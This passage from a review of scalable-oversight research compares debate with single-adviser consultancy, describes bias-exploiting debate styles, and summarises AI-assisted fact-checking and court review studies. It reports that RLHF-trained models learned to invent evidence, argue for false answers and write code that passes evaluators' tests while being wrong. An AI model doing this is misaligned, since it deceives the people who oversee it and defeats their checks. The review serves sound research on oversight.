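| Michael and colleagues | The story | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | The story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Expertise and sources | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Expertise | 41–51% | 49% | 58% |

In all four experiments, judges did about ten points better with a debate than with one adviser. But they were right much less often when they lacked expertise. The questions, debaters and judges all differed, so the lack of expertise may not explain the whole drop.

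The gain that Carro and colleagues found is also weaker than it looks. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic, and judges in the debate group were right only 41.3% of the time before they read the debate. If the debate had merely confused them into guessing at random, their accuracy would still have risen to 50%, more than half of the gain to 57.6%. The judges in the consultancy group started at 51.3% and could not have improved by guessing. Even at face value, a verdict that is right 58% of the time is a poor basis for rewarding an AI system.

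Developers could use only the verdicts that judges feel sure about. Of the judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after a debate, 75% were right, but only about 28% of judges were that confident. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, where judges lacked only the story, a similar filter kept 65% of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of them.

Carro and colleagues also combined the verdicts of several people. When votes were weighted by confidence, groups were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. Discussing the case did not help, as people were right 63.0% of the time beforehand and 62.2% afterward. This is a narrow test of the assumption that combining answers preserves their quality, because everyone answered the same question, whereas people in a tree answer different ones.

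The last of the four assumptions is that a model can learn to take the human's place. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges and got mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not statistically significant. None of three small open models improved. Nobody had trained these models to imitate the human judges, so this evidence is indirect. Still, developers can't assume that a debate that helps a person will also help the model that replaces them.

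### Strong beliefs and slanted speeches

Judges usually already have opinions about a question. In Rahman and colleagues' study, people who accepted the scientific consensus on Covid-19 were right 71.1% of the time after a debate and 55.9% of the time after a consultancy, which has only one adviser. For sceptics the figures were 69.0% and 64.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Consultancy was especially harmful when the adviser was wrong and the judge had started out right. About half of these judges changed their minds.

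An opposing debater doesn't fully protect judges from persuasion either. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, analysed the verdicts of 369 people who each read one AI debate about a detective story in a session of about 15 minutes. One debater accused the true culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side's speeches used a style designed to exploit a known bias in human judgement. On average, this style moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right. Only 30% of the participants could identify the side using it, and they chose that side less often than the other participants did.

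The figure probably overstates how well an arbitrary slant would work, because Liu and colleagues kept only slanted versions that had already changed at least one AI judge's verdict. They also told the debaters to use these styles, so the experiment doesn't show that debaters would learn them in training. But training rewards whatever wins, so both sides would have the same reason to learn them, and they did not test debates in which both sides used them.

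Judges were also more accurate when the honest side spoke first. This result is harder to interpret because there were only four stories and the speaking order was the same in every debate about a given story. The two stories in which the honest side went first may have been easier.

The study raises a problem for the assumption of self-containment that the hidden stories do not. H may have all the facts she needs and still answer differently depending on their wording.

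### What training on approval does to hurried judges

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI systems learn persuasive habits without being told to. They trained small language models in the ordinary way, using a reward that stood in for human approval, and asked people to judge answers from before and after the training. For questions about QuALITY stories, 35 evaluators had three minutes each and could look at the story. At an ordinary reading speed, they could read 750 words in that time, or about 15% of a 5,000-word story. For programming problems, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it.

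Training raised evaluators' approval of the model's answers by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely increased how often the answers were correct. Evaluators approved 41.0% of the model's wrong answers about stories before training and 65.1% afterwards. With a reward based on a more general set of human preferences, this rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. For wrong programs, the approval rate rose by about 18 points.

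In the programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for any program that passed the two simplest tests available, because students in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The model learned to write programs that passed the evaluators' tests but were partly wrong. Its code also became harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for. On the story questions, it learned to select or invent evidence and to argue consistently for false answers.

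Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limits, so they can't say how much of the problem came from haste. Giving the people who supply the training data more time may not solve it. In one of the story experiments, the reward came from a model trained on the judgments of evaluators who had no time limit, and the trained system still became more misleading.

This is the most direct test so far of what happens when a system learns from many short human judgements. The reward model predicted approval reasonably well, which roughly satisfies the fourth assumption. But the system trained on those predictions produced answers that people wrongly approved of. The models were tiny by today's standards, and a more capable system might either produce better answers or hide its errors better.

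### Help that people can check

AI assistance may make up for a lack of time if people can check it quickly. Jain and colleagues looked at this in their fact-checking study, in which the AI rater was more accurate than people overall. They ran the AI rater 50 times on each sentence and treated the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. Human judgement could still add something on the 280 sentences (out of 1,918) where that confidence was 62% or less. A majority vote of people was right on 71.3% of these sentences, compared with 60.5% for the AI rater.

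The researchers then compared ten groups of about 70 people. One group worked without help, and each of the other nine got a different kind of help. People took about four minutes to rate each sentence. On the 280 difficult sentences, people without help were right 69.3% of the time on average. Search results with quoted evidence raised this to 73.3%. When people also saw the AI rater's reasoning and verdict, they were right about 85% of the time when the verdict was right, but did worse than people without help when it was wrong. Overall, these effects cancelled out.

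One group saw two AI reports that argued for opposite verdicts, much like a single-round debate. Their accuracy was no better or worse than without help, perhaps because they ignored both reports. Unlike the judges in Khan and colleagues' study, who had only the debaters' evidence, these raters could search the web.

The best system accepted the AI rater's verdict when the AI rater was confident and otherwise used a majority vote of people who had seen the evidence. It was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI rater alone. In a later round, people had more practice, and those without help were right 82.7% of the time across all the sentences, up from 75.1%. The evidence no longer helped, and the full report with its verdict and confidence made people less accurate. People in the later round also spent about 4.6 minutes on each sentence, up from 2.4, so some of the improvement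 may have come from slower work.

Jain and colleagues had people rate single sentences because reliable labels are easier to collect for sentences than for whole answers. Their study therefore tests whether people can judge the parts of an answer, but not whether those judgments combine into an accurate judgment of the whole. An answer can mislead by leaving something out even if every sentence in it is true.

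*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) included both steps. A default judgment is a ruling in favour of one side because the other never responded, as often happens when companies sue over unpaid debts. Court staff in Los Angeles have about four minutes to check each case against more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers examined 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment and found that it should have refused 4% of them because of serious defects.

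Sixty-six law students received 80 minutes of training and then had ten minutes to review each of 12 cases. A case file averaged about 55 pages, which left about 11 seconds a page. In half of the reviews, the student saw an AI assistant's recommendation on each requirement, with links to the supporting lines in the file.

 The students with the assistant were right on 5.3 percentage points more of the requirements and took about a quarter less time.

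The assistant helped students most when they had to search the file for a fact. With it, their accuracy rose from 78% to 88% on the date of the last payment and from 86% to 95% on the balance of the debt. The gain was smaller, and not statistically significant, when they had to reason about who had owned the debt at each stage. This fits the distinction between missing information and missing skill, because the assistant mainly saved students from reading 55 pages.

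Students accepted a few wrong recommendations that they would probably have rejected on their own, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. Unlike Jain and colleagues' raters, they benefited overall even though they saw the AI system's verdict. One likely reason is that this assistant was right 87% to 98% of the time, depending on the requirement, so trusting it did little harm. Another is that students could check a cited line in seconds.

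The study comes closest to testing splitting and combining with human judges. Lawyers divided each case into small questions, and a fixed rule combined the answers, so that a requirement failed if any part of it failed. Without the assistant, students were right on 78% to 97% of cases for each single requirement, but errors added up, and they were right on only 73% when the question was whether a case had any of the defects a creditor could correct. The assistant raised this to 83%. Evidence about the most serious defects is thin, because only 11 of the 204 reviews in each group involved one. Students without the assistant rejected eight of these, and students with it rejected nine.

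### Whether honesty pays

The court's assistant was not trying to deceive anyone. A student who copied all its recommendations would have scored almost as well as one who checked them, without providing any oversight. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, use this problem to argue that the judge's accuracy is the wrong measure. They imagine a scheme called OpenTrust, in which the judge believes whatever the AI system says. Because current models usually answer the questions in such tests correctly, OpenTrust would score very well while providing no supervision.

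They also criticise consultancy as a standard of comparison. If debate beats it, this shows that hearing both sides every time is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. That is worth knowing, but it is a low standard to meet. The same criticism applies to all four experiments in the table above.

Their alternative measures how much better an AI system does by arguing for the truth. Let p_T be the probability that the judge gives the right answer after the system has argued for it, and let p_F be the probability that she gives the wrong answer after the system has argued for that instead. The agent score difference is

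log p_T − log p_F

If the judge believes an honest system with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of the two is about 0.29. If she believes both equally, the difference is 0, and the system has no reason to be honest. The two probabilities need not add to 1, because they come from separate conversations. In a debate between identical systems that speak at the same time, the judge sees the same transcript either way, so the measure depends only on how much she believes the right answer.

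In a small trial with 100 school mathematics problems, the debaters had a calculator and the judge did not. Debate gave honesty the largest advantage. Consultancy did worse than having the judge answer alone, apparently because talking to the adviser made the judge easier to mislead. However, the judge was the small model GPT-4o mini, and nobody has run this benchmark with human judges. The benchmark also relies on models to lie convincingly when told to, which GPT-4 did poorly in Michael and colleagues' study.

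In every experiment with human judges, the judges were given a question and chose between two verdicts, one of which the researchers knew to be right. None of the experiments therefore tested whether hard problems can be split into self-contained units. In the court study, lawyers had worked out the parts beforehand from a statute that lists what a creditor has to show, but a city choosing between two transit systems has no such list.

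To test this assumption, researchers would need a task that experts can check but no judge could do in the time allowed. During the experiment, people or an AI system would have to split the task and give the parts to judges who don't know the whole task. Researchers could then compare the combined verdict with the experts' answer and see whether the judges noticed when a part left something out.
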